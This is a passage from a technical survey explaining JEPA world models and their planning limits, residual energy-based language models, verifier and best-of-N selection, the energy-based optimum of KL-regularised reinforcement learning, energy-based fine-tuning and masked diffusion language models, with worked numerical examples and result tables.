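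In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) trained LeWorldModel without the constraint on Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. Simple classifiers could then recover nothing about the block or the agent from the embeddings. LeWAM, a later model, also learns to predict actions, which was enough to prevent complete collapse, but removing the constraint still lowered its planning success on Push-T by 25.3 percentage points.

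The constraint can also hurt performance. LeWorldModel did worse than DINO-WM and PLDM on the simplest task, moving between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest that so few facts vary in this environment that spreading them over 192 dimensions distorts the embeddings. *Sub-JEPA* (2026) loosens the constraint by applying the Gaussian test to several smaller subspaces instead of the whole embedding.

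### Planning as a search for low energy

To plan with LeWorldModel, one supplies a picture of the goal. The encoder turns the current view and the goal picture into embeddings, and the planner looks for the actions a1 to aH that minimise

C = |predicted embedding after a1, ..., aH − goal embedding|²

H is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. In the lamp room, suppose the embedding uses ones and zeros to record whether it is day, whether the lamp is on and whether the room is bright, in that order. The room is now dark at night, (0, 0, 0), and the goal picture shows it lit, (0, 1, 1). Waiting leaves the room as it is, at a squared distance of 2 from the goal. Flipping the switch leads to (0, 1, 1), at a distance of 0, so the planner flips the switch.

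A robot has too many possible action sequences to try all of them. LeWorldModel uses the cross-entropy method, which draws random sequences, keeps those with the lowest C, and draws new ones similar to them, over several rounds. The robot carries out only the first few actions of the best plan, then takes a new picture and plans again, which keeps prediction errors from building up. Engineers call this model predictive control.

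LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters and can train on a single graphics processor in a few hours. It plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, because it represents a frame with about 200 times fewer tokens. It beat DINO-WM on Push-T and a task with a two-jointed arm, but did slightly worse at moving a cube with a simulated robot arm.

### LeWAM and learned proposals

LeWorldModel starts its search from random actions, most of which are useless for tasks such as hanging a tool on a hook. Fu and colleagues' LeWAM, released in October 2026, learns to predict the results of actions and also to generate the actions, by turning random noise into sequences like those in the recordings. At each stage of planning, LeWAM generates actions, predicts the resulting state, and generates further actions from there. It then adjusts all the actions in each plan by following the gradient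 of the distance to the goal, and chooses the plan that ends closest.

On tasks involving contact with objects, this raised the success rate from 28.6% for earlier JEPA planners to 89.7%. On four tasks with the goal 100 steps away, it rose from 10.9% to 46.2%. LeWAM also produced plans about 32 times faster than LeWorldModel.

Much of the improvement comes from LeWAM's learned action proposals, so the result supports them at least as strongly as it supports planning with an energy. On four tasks, LeWAM succeeded 86.7% of the time when it carried out its proposals without searching for low energy. Adding the search raised success on Push-T by 14.7 percentage points. LeWAM also failed on more than half of the 100-step goals.

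On physical robots, LeWAM completed only 30 of 90 trials over three tasks. Diffusion Policy, an established method for imitating demonstrations, completed 35, and π0.5, a much larger model that takes pictures and instructions as input, completed 26. These differences are small for 90 trials. LeWAM carried out its proposals directly in these tests, so the results don't measure its planning. Fu and colleagues trained or adapted LeWAM separately for each task and robot.

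(A different model from the same month, in *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026), is also called LeWAM. It plans by searching over the noise from which it generates actions.)

### Good predictions and unreachable goals

Even a planner with perfect predictions can fail on a distant goal. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) replaced the learned predictor in a robot planner with the real simulator. The planner looked five steps ahead and chose the actions that brought the robot's hand and the objects closest to the target. It succeeded 92% of the time with targets five steps away, but only 41% with targets twenty steps away. With the learned predictor, success at twenty steps was 40%, so better predictions could hardly have helped.

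Getting closer to a goal isn't always progress towards it. Suppose a robot stands at a wall, one metre from a goal on the other side, and the only door is four metres to the left. Reaching the goal through the door takes nine one-metre steps. After five of them, the robot is four metres from the goal, further than when it started. A planner that looks five steps ahead will therefore stay at the wall, while one that looks nine steps ahead will find the door.

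Alrasheed and colleagues found that planners with five-step predictions ranked an expert's actions reliably only for targets five to ten steps away, although the tasks took 16 to 53 steps. Predicting as far ahead as the goal extended this range, but making the predictor 81 times larger or training it on longer sequences of predictions did not. For distant goals, the planner succeeded 23% of the time when it relied only on its predictions and 30% when it replanned from new observations. Success rose to 47% when it predicted as far ahead as the goal, and to 76% when an expert demonstration supplied nearby targets along the way.

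Other researchers have also traced the fault to the planning objective. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) reports that changing only the planning objective of a published world model raised the share of distant goals it reached from 26% to 98%, and from 14% to 70% with the original authors' weights. The best objectives reflected whether the robot could reach a state, not how close the state's embedding was to the goal's. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) likewise keeps the world model frozen and examines whether its planner is aiming for the wrong target.

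*Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) changes the training instead. Its method learns which states the robot can reach within a given number of steps. The negative examples include later states from the same recording that would take too long to reach. A Gaussian constraint doesn't supply these hard negatives.

Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, point out in *AdaJEPA* that world models usually stay frozen after training. Planning can then fail if the surroundings change and make the predictions inaccurate.

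### How energy-based are these systems?

LeCun presents JEPA as an energy-based alternative to generating the future piece by piece, but many JEPA planners also work piece by piece. *ActField* (2026) describes the standard procedure as an autoregressive rollout, in which each predicted embedding becomes the input for the next prediction. Maes and colleagues also call LeWorldModel autoregressive, and warn that its errors accumulate as it predicts further ahead. LeCun's argument that errors compound in language models therefore applies to these planners too, and they recover by replanning from new observations.

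The prediction error is also closely related to an ordinary probability. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation*, point out that a squared distance is, up to a constant, the negative log-probability under a bell curve centred on the prediction. If the width of the curve is fixed, its normaliser is the same for every frame and action. For a fixed encoder, adding up a JEPA's errors over a video therefore gives, up to a constant, the negative log-probability of the sequence of embeddings under an autoregressive model. The partition function is easy to compute because the model assumes a bell curve for each future embedding.

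Planning is the more distinctively energy-based part. Dai and Du describe it as a search in which costs and constraints add to the energy and rewards subtract from it. The planner compares complete action sequences and can revise an early action because of its effect on the outcome, which a language model can't do with a token it has already written. However, the usual energy measures only how far the final predicted state is from the goal, not whether the predicted path is coherent, so a search can settle on a path that looks short in the embedding space but doesn't exist in the world.

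People also write this energy by hand after training, as Hu and colleagues observe. It does not account for how plausible a goal is under the model. It also fails when an action can have several outcomes. Suppose action A leads to position 10 or −10 with equal probability, action B always leads to 4, and the goal is 10. A model that predicts a single outcome predicts the average, which is 0 for A and 4 for B. The squared distances from the goal are 100 and 36, so the planner chooses B, which never reaches the goal.

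Hu and colleagues' model, S-JEPA, learns the energy it plans with. Its predictor learns to remove noise from the embedding of a future frame, given the current state and a series of actions. S-JEPA scores a plan by adding noise to the goal's embedding and measuring how well the predictor restores the goal under that plan. In the example, with moderate noise, the predictor can restore 10 under action A because 10 is one of A's outcomes, but under action B it pulls the answer towards 4. If the noise erases the goal completely, the predictor can only return the average outcome, and the score becomes the ordinary squared distance.

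Averaged over noise levels with suitable weights, this score gives an upper bound on the negative log-probability of the goal under the plan. The predictor goes directly to the end of the plan, without a step-by-step rollout. In a simulation with uncertain outcomes, S-JEPA reached the goal in 86% of cases, compared with 38% for the squared distance. On a real robot arm, it completed 85 of 100 trials, compared with 60. S-JEPA still ranks the correct actions no better than chance when the goal is further ahead than the longest interval it trained on.

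### LeCun's case and the replies

Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun left Meta to build world models at a start-up, AMI, and argued at a conference in July 2026 that large language models are a dead end. 蒋 (2026) gives the core of his argument in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, an article in Chinese on competing approaches to world models. LeCun can't see how a system could count as an intelligent agent if it can't foresee the consequences of its own actions, and he thinks it should learn to do so by observing the world. He went further at ECCV 2026, a computer vision conference, where he called predicting pixels a false problem, according to *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, a report by the Chinese technology site 雷峰网. The site sums up the talk as a warning that language and tokens alone will never get AI into the physical world.

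An experiment supports the point about consequences. Alrasheed and colleagues took a robot policy that proposes actions directly from pictures and instructions, and used a JEPA-based world model to choose among eight of the policy's proposals. The success rate across 16 tasks rose from 65% to 77%. This shows that predicting outcomes helps, but not that the predictor has to be a JEPA, since interactive video models also predict the outcomes of actions.

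The claim that language models can't learn how the world is structured has weaker support. 蒋's article cites the taxi study as evidence that such models have descriptions of journeys but no mental map. A month later, Beckmann and colleagues found that map inside one of the study's own models. This removes one of the best-known examples on LeCun's side, but the result concerns a small, closed world with fixed rules, so it doesn't show that a chatbot understands how to fold a shirt. The general-purpose models GPT-6 Astra and Gemini-4 Argon also score well above V-JEPA on the IntPhys 2 test of impossible events.

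According to 蒋, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell questions the term "world model", which she says has come to stand for everything current AI systems lack. Nobody has settled what such a model must represent, or whether an internal representation of physical reality would produce the flexible intelligence of a five-year-old. Mitchell also thinks that language models often go wrong on maps and physical situations, so she is not defending a reliance on text.

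The results from JEPA planners are another reason for caution. LeWorldModel and LeWAM have fewer than 20 million parameters and have succeeded mostly in simulations of single tasks. LeCun could fairly answer that language models have had far more money and data, and that small models that learn control from raw video in hours are a promising start. It isn't clear from the experiments so far whether the method will stall on longer tasks.

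The two designs are converging. LeCun criticizes generative video models for devoting effort to unpredictable detail, but a standard JEPA can predict only one future for each action. *Denoising Predictive Coding* (Kwak, 2026) combines the two approaches by turning a video generative model into a JEPA. The model learns to remove noise from future embeddings, given past ones, and the same denoising error trains the encoder. It can therefore represent several possible futures without generating pixels or relying on an encoder fixed in advance. On real driving and navigation data, this worked better than either a frozen encoder or a single predicted future. A robot-control version, trained from scratch on 4,500 hours of data, performed about as well as recent models with far more parameters.

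## Combining sequential generation with whole-answer scores

One way to combine the two kinds of model is to generate candidate answers with an autoregressive model, which can write fluent text quickly, and select among them with an energy function, which can score each finished answer as a whole. The formula for this combination also describes selection by reward models and verifiers, and it gives the ideal result of a common kind of reinforcement learning for chatbots.

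### The residual model

A residual energy-based model multiplies a language model's probability for a whole text x by a correction:

P(x) = P_LM(x) × exp(−E(x)) / Z

In the model P(x) = P_LM(x) exp(−E(x)) / Z, P_LM is a fixed autoregressive model and E is a learned energy that depends on the whole text x. Dai and Du point out that any energy-based model can be written this way. Z is then the average of exp(−E) over texts the language model generates, so one can estimate it by sampling from the language model, which is easy.

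Suppose a weak language model has to continue the story "It was night, and Ann had switched off the lamp. She". It chooses among three continuations and gives too much probability to one that is a common phrase but doesn't fit the story.

| Continuation | P_LM | Energy | P_LM × exp(−E) | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "read her book until midnight" | 0.6 | 3 | 0.030 | 0.08 |
| "felt her way to the door" | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.82 |
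| "lit a candle and read" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.037 | 0.10 |

The fourth column adds up to Z, which is 0.367.

Real texts have too many continuations to list, so one draws several candidates from the language model and picks one with probability proportional to exp(−E). The weights leave out P_LM because it already determines how often each candidate is drawn. With one candidate, E has no effect, so Ann reads in the dark 60% of the time. With two, this falls to 39%, and as the number of candidates grows, it approaches the correct 8%.

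### Training the energy to spot generated text

In *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) trained the energy by noise-contrastive estimation, using text generated by the language model as the noise. P_LM then cancels, so the task is to tell real text from generated text. With equal numbers of both, the network's probability that a text is real is 1 / (1 + exp(E)).

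The ideal energy is the logarithm of the ratio of P_LM(x) to the true probability of x. If the language model produces some text three times as often as it should, the text's energy should be log 3, or about 1.1. Multiplying the model's probability by exp(−1.1) then divides it by three, which gives the true probability.

Deng and colleagues gave their models 120 tokens of a news article and had them continue it for 40 tokens. The table shows perplexity on held-out articles, where lower is better. The hybrids' figures are approximate because their Z is estimated by sampling.

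| Model | Parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 203 million | 14.9 |
| Larger language model | 408 million | 13.9 |
| Small language model plus left-to-right energy network | 406 million | 13.8 |
| Small language model plus two-directional energy network | 406 million | 12.4 |

Adding a score for the whole text hardly helped when the energy network processed the text from left to right. It helped much more when the network used context on both sides of each word. This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of direction than the detection experiments described earlier, although the two networks also differed in pretraining.

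Human raters preferred the two-directional hybrid's continuations to those of a language model of the same total size on 56% of 333 news passages. Deng and colleagues drew 10,000 candidates for each continuation, which is a lot of computation for a modest preference.

In a follow-up, *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text*, Bakhtin, Deng and colleagues (2020) found that a network about the size of the generator could tell real news from generated news 88.4% of the time. Using the generator's own probability for the text gave 50.8% accuracy, about the same as guessing. A separate score helps because a generator's probabilities are a poor guide to its own mistakes, which occur where those probabilities are wrong. Choosing candidates by energy also made the output harder to detect, though a separately trained detector still caught most of it. The detector took 31.8% of the hybrid's texts for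 human writing, compared with 17.8% of the language model's.

However, the energy function had learned to recognize generated text rather than real text. It assigned lower energy to blocks of random tokens than to real writing, and changing a few names in a text could flip its classification. The hybrid can tolerate this because the language model already gives random text almost no probability, but on its own, such an energy function is an unreliable test of coherence. A network trained on books also transferred poorly to Wikipedia articles, where it was right only 59.1% of the time.

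These language models were thousands of times smaller than the largest current ones. A stronger generator makes fewer obvious mistakes, so the energy function has less to correct and the remaining errors are harder to detect.

Training can also score single tokens instead of whole texts, which avoids slowly generating complete negative samples. *MonArc* (Klein) reports that a small model trained this way needed about half as much text as an ordinary language model to reach the same loss. Each training step took about 2.3 times as long, so the total computation was roughly the same.

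### Choosing answers with a verifier

Developers often have a language model write several answers and then pick one using a verifier, such as a program's tests, or a reward model, which is a network that predicts how good people will find an answer. If r is the resulting score, this kind of selection aims at the distribution

P(answer) = P_LM(answer) × exp(r(answer) / λ) / Z

This is the residual model again, with −r/λ as the energy. λ is a positive temperature, and a smaller λ gives the score more influence. If r is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, then as λ approaches zero, only correct answers remain, with the same relative probabilities as before the reweighting. Drawing answers until the verifier accepts one gives an exact sample from this distribution. If one answer in 50 is correct, this takes 50 attempts on average.

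Another common method, best-of-N, draws N answers from a language model and keeps the one with the highest score. Dai and Du explain that this too samples from a residual model, with a score based on how an answer ranks among the language model's other answers. The KL divergence of best-of-N from the language model is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 3.6 for 100 answers.

Selecting among answers helps only if the generator produces a good one. If 1% of a model's answers are correct, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one correct answer, but if one in 10,000 is correct, the chance falls to 1%. Deng and colleagues name this dependence on the generator as the main limitation of their method. A weak generator also provides poor noise samples for training the scoring model, because its texts are too easy to tell apart from real ones.

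A flawed scorer causes the opposite problem, in which more candidates make the results worse. Suppose 1% of answers are correct and score 1, 0.1% are wrong but score 2 because of a flaw in the scorer, and the rest score 0. The table shows how often best-of-N returns a correct answer.

| Candidates | Correct answer chosen |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | less than 0.01% |

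With 10,000 candidates, at least one almost always gets an undeservedly high score because of the flaw. Using fewer candidates or a higher λ reduces this problem, but also limits how much a good scorer can help.

Scoring only finished answers wastes computation on those that went wrong early. Choosing each token correctly requires averaging exp(r/λ) over every possible completion, which is as hard as computing Z. Developers therefore train networks to estimate this average from a partial answer. Sequential Monte Carlo extends several partial answers in parallel and uses the estimates to decide which to copy and which to drop.

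The language model's own probability can also serve as the score, which amounts to raising each whole answer's probability to a power. The usual practice instead sharpens the probabilities one token at a time. In an example from Dai and Du, token A leads to one answer with probability 0.4, and token B leads to three answers with probability 0.2 each. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers gives A a weight of 0.16 and B a weight of 0.12, so A is more likely. Squaring the next-token probabilities gives A 0.16 and B 0.36, so B is more likely.

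According to Dai and Du, Karan and Du found that sampling from the sharpened whole-answer distribution made untuned language models about as accurate as models trained with reinforcement learning, in the subject area used for that training. Their method needed no verifier or further training. It repeatedly rewrote the answer from a random point onwards and accepted or rejected the change by comparing probabilities. The improvement therefore came from applying the same network's probabilities to whole answers.

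### Why reinforcement learning has an energy-based optimum

Drawing and scoring many candidates takes extra computation for every question. Reinforcement learning moves most of this work into training. A common version adjusts the language model to maximise

average reward − β × KL(new model, original model)

The second term penalises the new model for moving away from the original one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Among all possible distributions over answers, the best is

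P*(answer) = P_LM(answer) × exp(r(answer) / β) / Z

To see why, solve this equation for the reward, which gives r = β × (log P* − log P_LM + log Z). Substituting this into the objective cancels the P_LM terms and leaves

β × log Z − β × KL(new model, P*)

Z does not depend on the new model, and a KL divergence is never negative. The objective is therefore highest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens only when the new model equals P*.

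In the story about Ann, let the reward be minus the energy and let β be 1. Leaving the language model unchanged gives an objective of −1.9. Always choosing "felt her way to the door" gives the highest reward, but the KL penalty lowers the objective to −1.2. The reweighted probabilities in the earlier table give −1.0, which equals log Z and is the highest possible value.

Tan and Hong (2025) emphasise in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* that this result follows from the objective and doesn't depend on the training algorithm. As the penalty weight β approaches zero, P* concentrates on the answers with the highest reward, including any that exploit a flaw in the reward.

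The formula gives the best distribution, P*, but Blondel and colleagues explain that training is still needed because P* is hard to sample from. Reinforcement learning therefore distils P*, which depends on a score for whole answers, into an autoregressive model that approximates it.

The approximation tends to lose variety because this form of KL divergence heavily penalises the new model for giving answers that P* makes very unlikely, but penalises it less for no longer giving some good answers. Dai and Du contrast it with ordinary training on answers that a verifier has accepted. That method trains the model to cover all the accepted answers, at the risk of giving some probability to wrong ones. The model also learns nothing from questions the original model never gets right.

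### Energy-based fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards needs a way to check answers, which most text lacks. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, developed a method that needs only examples of real text:

1. The language model receives the beginning of a real text and writes several continuations, each 8 tokens long.
2. A frozen copy of the original model processes each continuation and the real one. Activity from layers a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way through gives a list of numbers, called features.
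3. Each continuation earns a reward for having features similar to the real continuation's, minus a penalty for being similar to the other generated continuations.
4. A reinforcement learning update makes continuations with higher rewards more likely.

The penalty stops the model from writing the same continuation every time. Together, the two parts of the reward push the average features of generated text towards those of real text. The model also trains on its own output, which addresses exposure bias.

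The name comes from a version of the objective that adds a KL penalty. The ideal solution to that version is the original model multiplied by exp(−E), where E is a weighted sum of the features. Jelassi and colleagues left out this penalty in their experiments. The method never computes E, and it produces an ordinary autoregressive model.

The 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open language model, was trained on programming questions. The table gives the best results for each method. Cross-entropy is the next-token loss on held-out text, so lower is better.

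| Training | Cross-entropy | Solved by the model's top answer | Solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.338 | 48.4% | 71.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.289 | 48.3% | 72.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on test results | 0.774 | 53.5% | 75.2% |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 0.207 | 54.8% | 77.1% |

Reinforcement learning and energy-based fine-tuning reach similar accuracy. When reinforcement learning started from a model that had already had supervised training, it did slightly better on single random attempts, scoring 52.9% against 51.0% for energy-based fine-tuning. The two methods differ more clearly in cross-entropy, which measures how well a model predicts real text. Reinforcement learning made cross-entropy much worse, while energy-based fine-tuning improved it even more than supervised fine-tuning, which directly trains the model to reduce it.

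Reinforcement learning on test results isn't possible with raw code that has no tests. Models trained on such code solved 52.4% of problems on a single attempt with energy-based fine-tuning, compared with 46.7% with supervised fine-tuning. Energy-based fine-tuning also raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from about 55% to 69%.

Eight tokens is much shorter than a whole answer, although the features of longer generated texts also moved closer to those of real texts. It is also unclear how much the meaning of the features matters, because a feature network with random weights worked only modestly worse. Each update takes longer than in supervised training, and Jelassi and colleagues haven't tested the method on models above 7 billion parameters.

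### Masked diffusion models

Masked diffusion language models fall between autoregressive and energy-based models. Like BERT, they are trained to predict randomly hidden tokens from the visible ones. To generate text, they start with every position hidden and fill in a few at a time. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) describes left-to-right order as one of the many orders such a model learns.

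A masked diffusion model can fill gaps anywhere, as an energy-based model can, and it works with ordinary probabilities for single tokens, as an autoregressive model does, without ever computing Z. But these probabilities may be inconsistent with each other. In the lamp room, a bright room at night has probability 0.297. This equals the probability of night times the probability of bright given night (0.594 × 0.5), and also the probability of bright times the probability of night given bright (0.696 × 0.427). If a model learns 0.5 instead of 0.427 for the probability of night given bright, the second calculation gives 0.348 while the first still gives 0.297. No joint distribution matches both, so the model's output depends on the order in which it fills the positions.

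Filling several positions at once causes a different problem. If only "night" is visible, the lamp is on with probability 0.5 and the room is bright with probability 0.5. A model that fills both positions in the same step draws them independently, so it breaks the brightness rule half the time. A model that fills them one after the other breaks it only 1.8% of the time.

*Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (Kim, Shah and colleagues, 2025) shows that generating the variables in any order gives the same distribution if the model has learned every prediction perfectly. For the lamp room, the model must learn 12 predictions, one for each variable and each possible set of other variables that are visible, whereas an autoregressive model needs only three. With thirty variables, the counts rise to about 16 billion for the first model and 30 for the autoregressive one. Some of these predictions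 are also much harder than others. On ordinary text, the paper's masked diffusion model had a loss of 3.171 when it predicted the words from left to right and 3.245 when it predicted them in random order.

Being able to choose the order helps a model on puzzles because it can fill the easy positions first. Kim and colleagues compared small models on Sudoku, including autoregressive models, some of which also learned from examples that showed a workable order for solving each puzzle. The harder puzzles needed trial and error or a strategy absent from the training data.

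| Model | Parameters | Ordinary puzzles | Harder puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, no order given | 42 million | 9.7% | – |
| Autoregressive, trained with solving order | 42 million | 87.2% | 32.6% |
| Masked diffusion, random order | 6 million | 6.9% | 3.6% |
| Masked diffusion, most probable value first | 6 million | 18.5% | 9.4% |
| Masked diffusion, clearest choice first | 6 million | 89.5% | 49.9% |

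The "clearest choice" is the cell with the largest gap between the probabilities of its two most probable values. Both kinds of model did well only when they filled the cells in a good order. Masked diffusion could find that order itself, with a seventh of the parameters, and it generalized better to harder puzzles.

The size of this effect varies. In *Scheduling Thoughts* (2026), a masked diffusion model with about a billion parameters solved 62.7% of Sudoku puzzles when it filled cells in random order and 82.0% when it first filled the cells it was most certain about.

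Two other results suggest that left-to-right generation isn't the main obstacle. *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned autoregressive model with 8 billion parameters scored 0 on 150 Sudoku puzzles, and attributes the better result of a 7-billion-parameter diffusion model to its architecture. But an autoregressive model with 80 billion parameters scored 63 without fine-tuning. In *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), autoregressive models that also learned to predict several later cells produced better 36 × 36 grids as the number of these cells grew, and so did diffusion models. Models with the same architecture that trained only on the next token got worse.

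A standard masked diffusion model can't change a position after filling it. *Leveraging Pretrained Language Models as Energy Functions for Glauber Dynamics Text Diffusion* (2026) removes this restriction by repeatedly hiding and refilling parts of a finished answer. On Sudoku, changing one cell at a time was much slower than hiding and refilling several at once, probably because the grid got stuck in arrangements that no single change could improve. Boltzmann machines get stuck in the same way.

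### What each approach costs

Adding a requirement is easiest with an energy-based model. Dai and Du describe work by Oarga and Du in which a network learned an energy for single constraints, such as the rule that two linked points in a graph must have different colours. Summing these energies gave a score for whole problems larger than any in training. Minimising the sum did better on most of the benchmarks than networks trained to output complete solutions, but it required a search with many candidates.

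One way to add a requirement to an autoregressive model is to multiply its next-token probabilities by those of a second model and normalise at each step. This doesn't give the product of the two models' distributions over whole texts, because the normaliser at each step depends on the tokens already chosen. Correcting the difference requires generating several candidates and weighting them.

In the table, the hybrid is an autoregressive generator with a separate score for whole answers.

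| Task | Autoregressive | Energy-based | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring a finished answer | One parallel pass gives an exact probability | One pass gives an energy, but a probability needs Z | One pass through each network, with Z estimated from the generator's samples |
| Sampling | One step per token gives an exact sample | Many repeated updates, which may mix slowly | Many complete candidates and a score for each, exact only in the limit |
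| Filling arbitrary gaps | Hard in general, because later text affects earlier choices | Fix the known parts and search for the rest | Propose text for the gap and weight it by its fit with what follows, which may take many candidates |
| Adding a constraint | Retrain, or discard answers that break it | Add an energy term and search again | Add a term to the score, which may take many more candidates |
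| Training | One parallel pass per text, with an exact likelihood | Slow sampling, or an objective that avoids Z | Ordinary training for the generator, then a classifier trained on its output |
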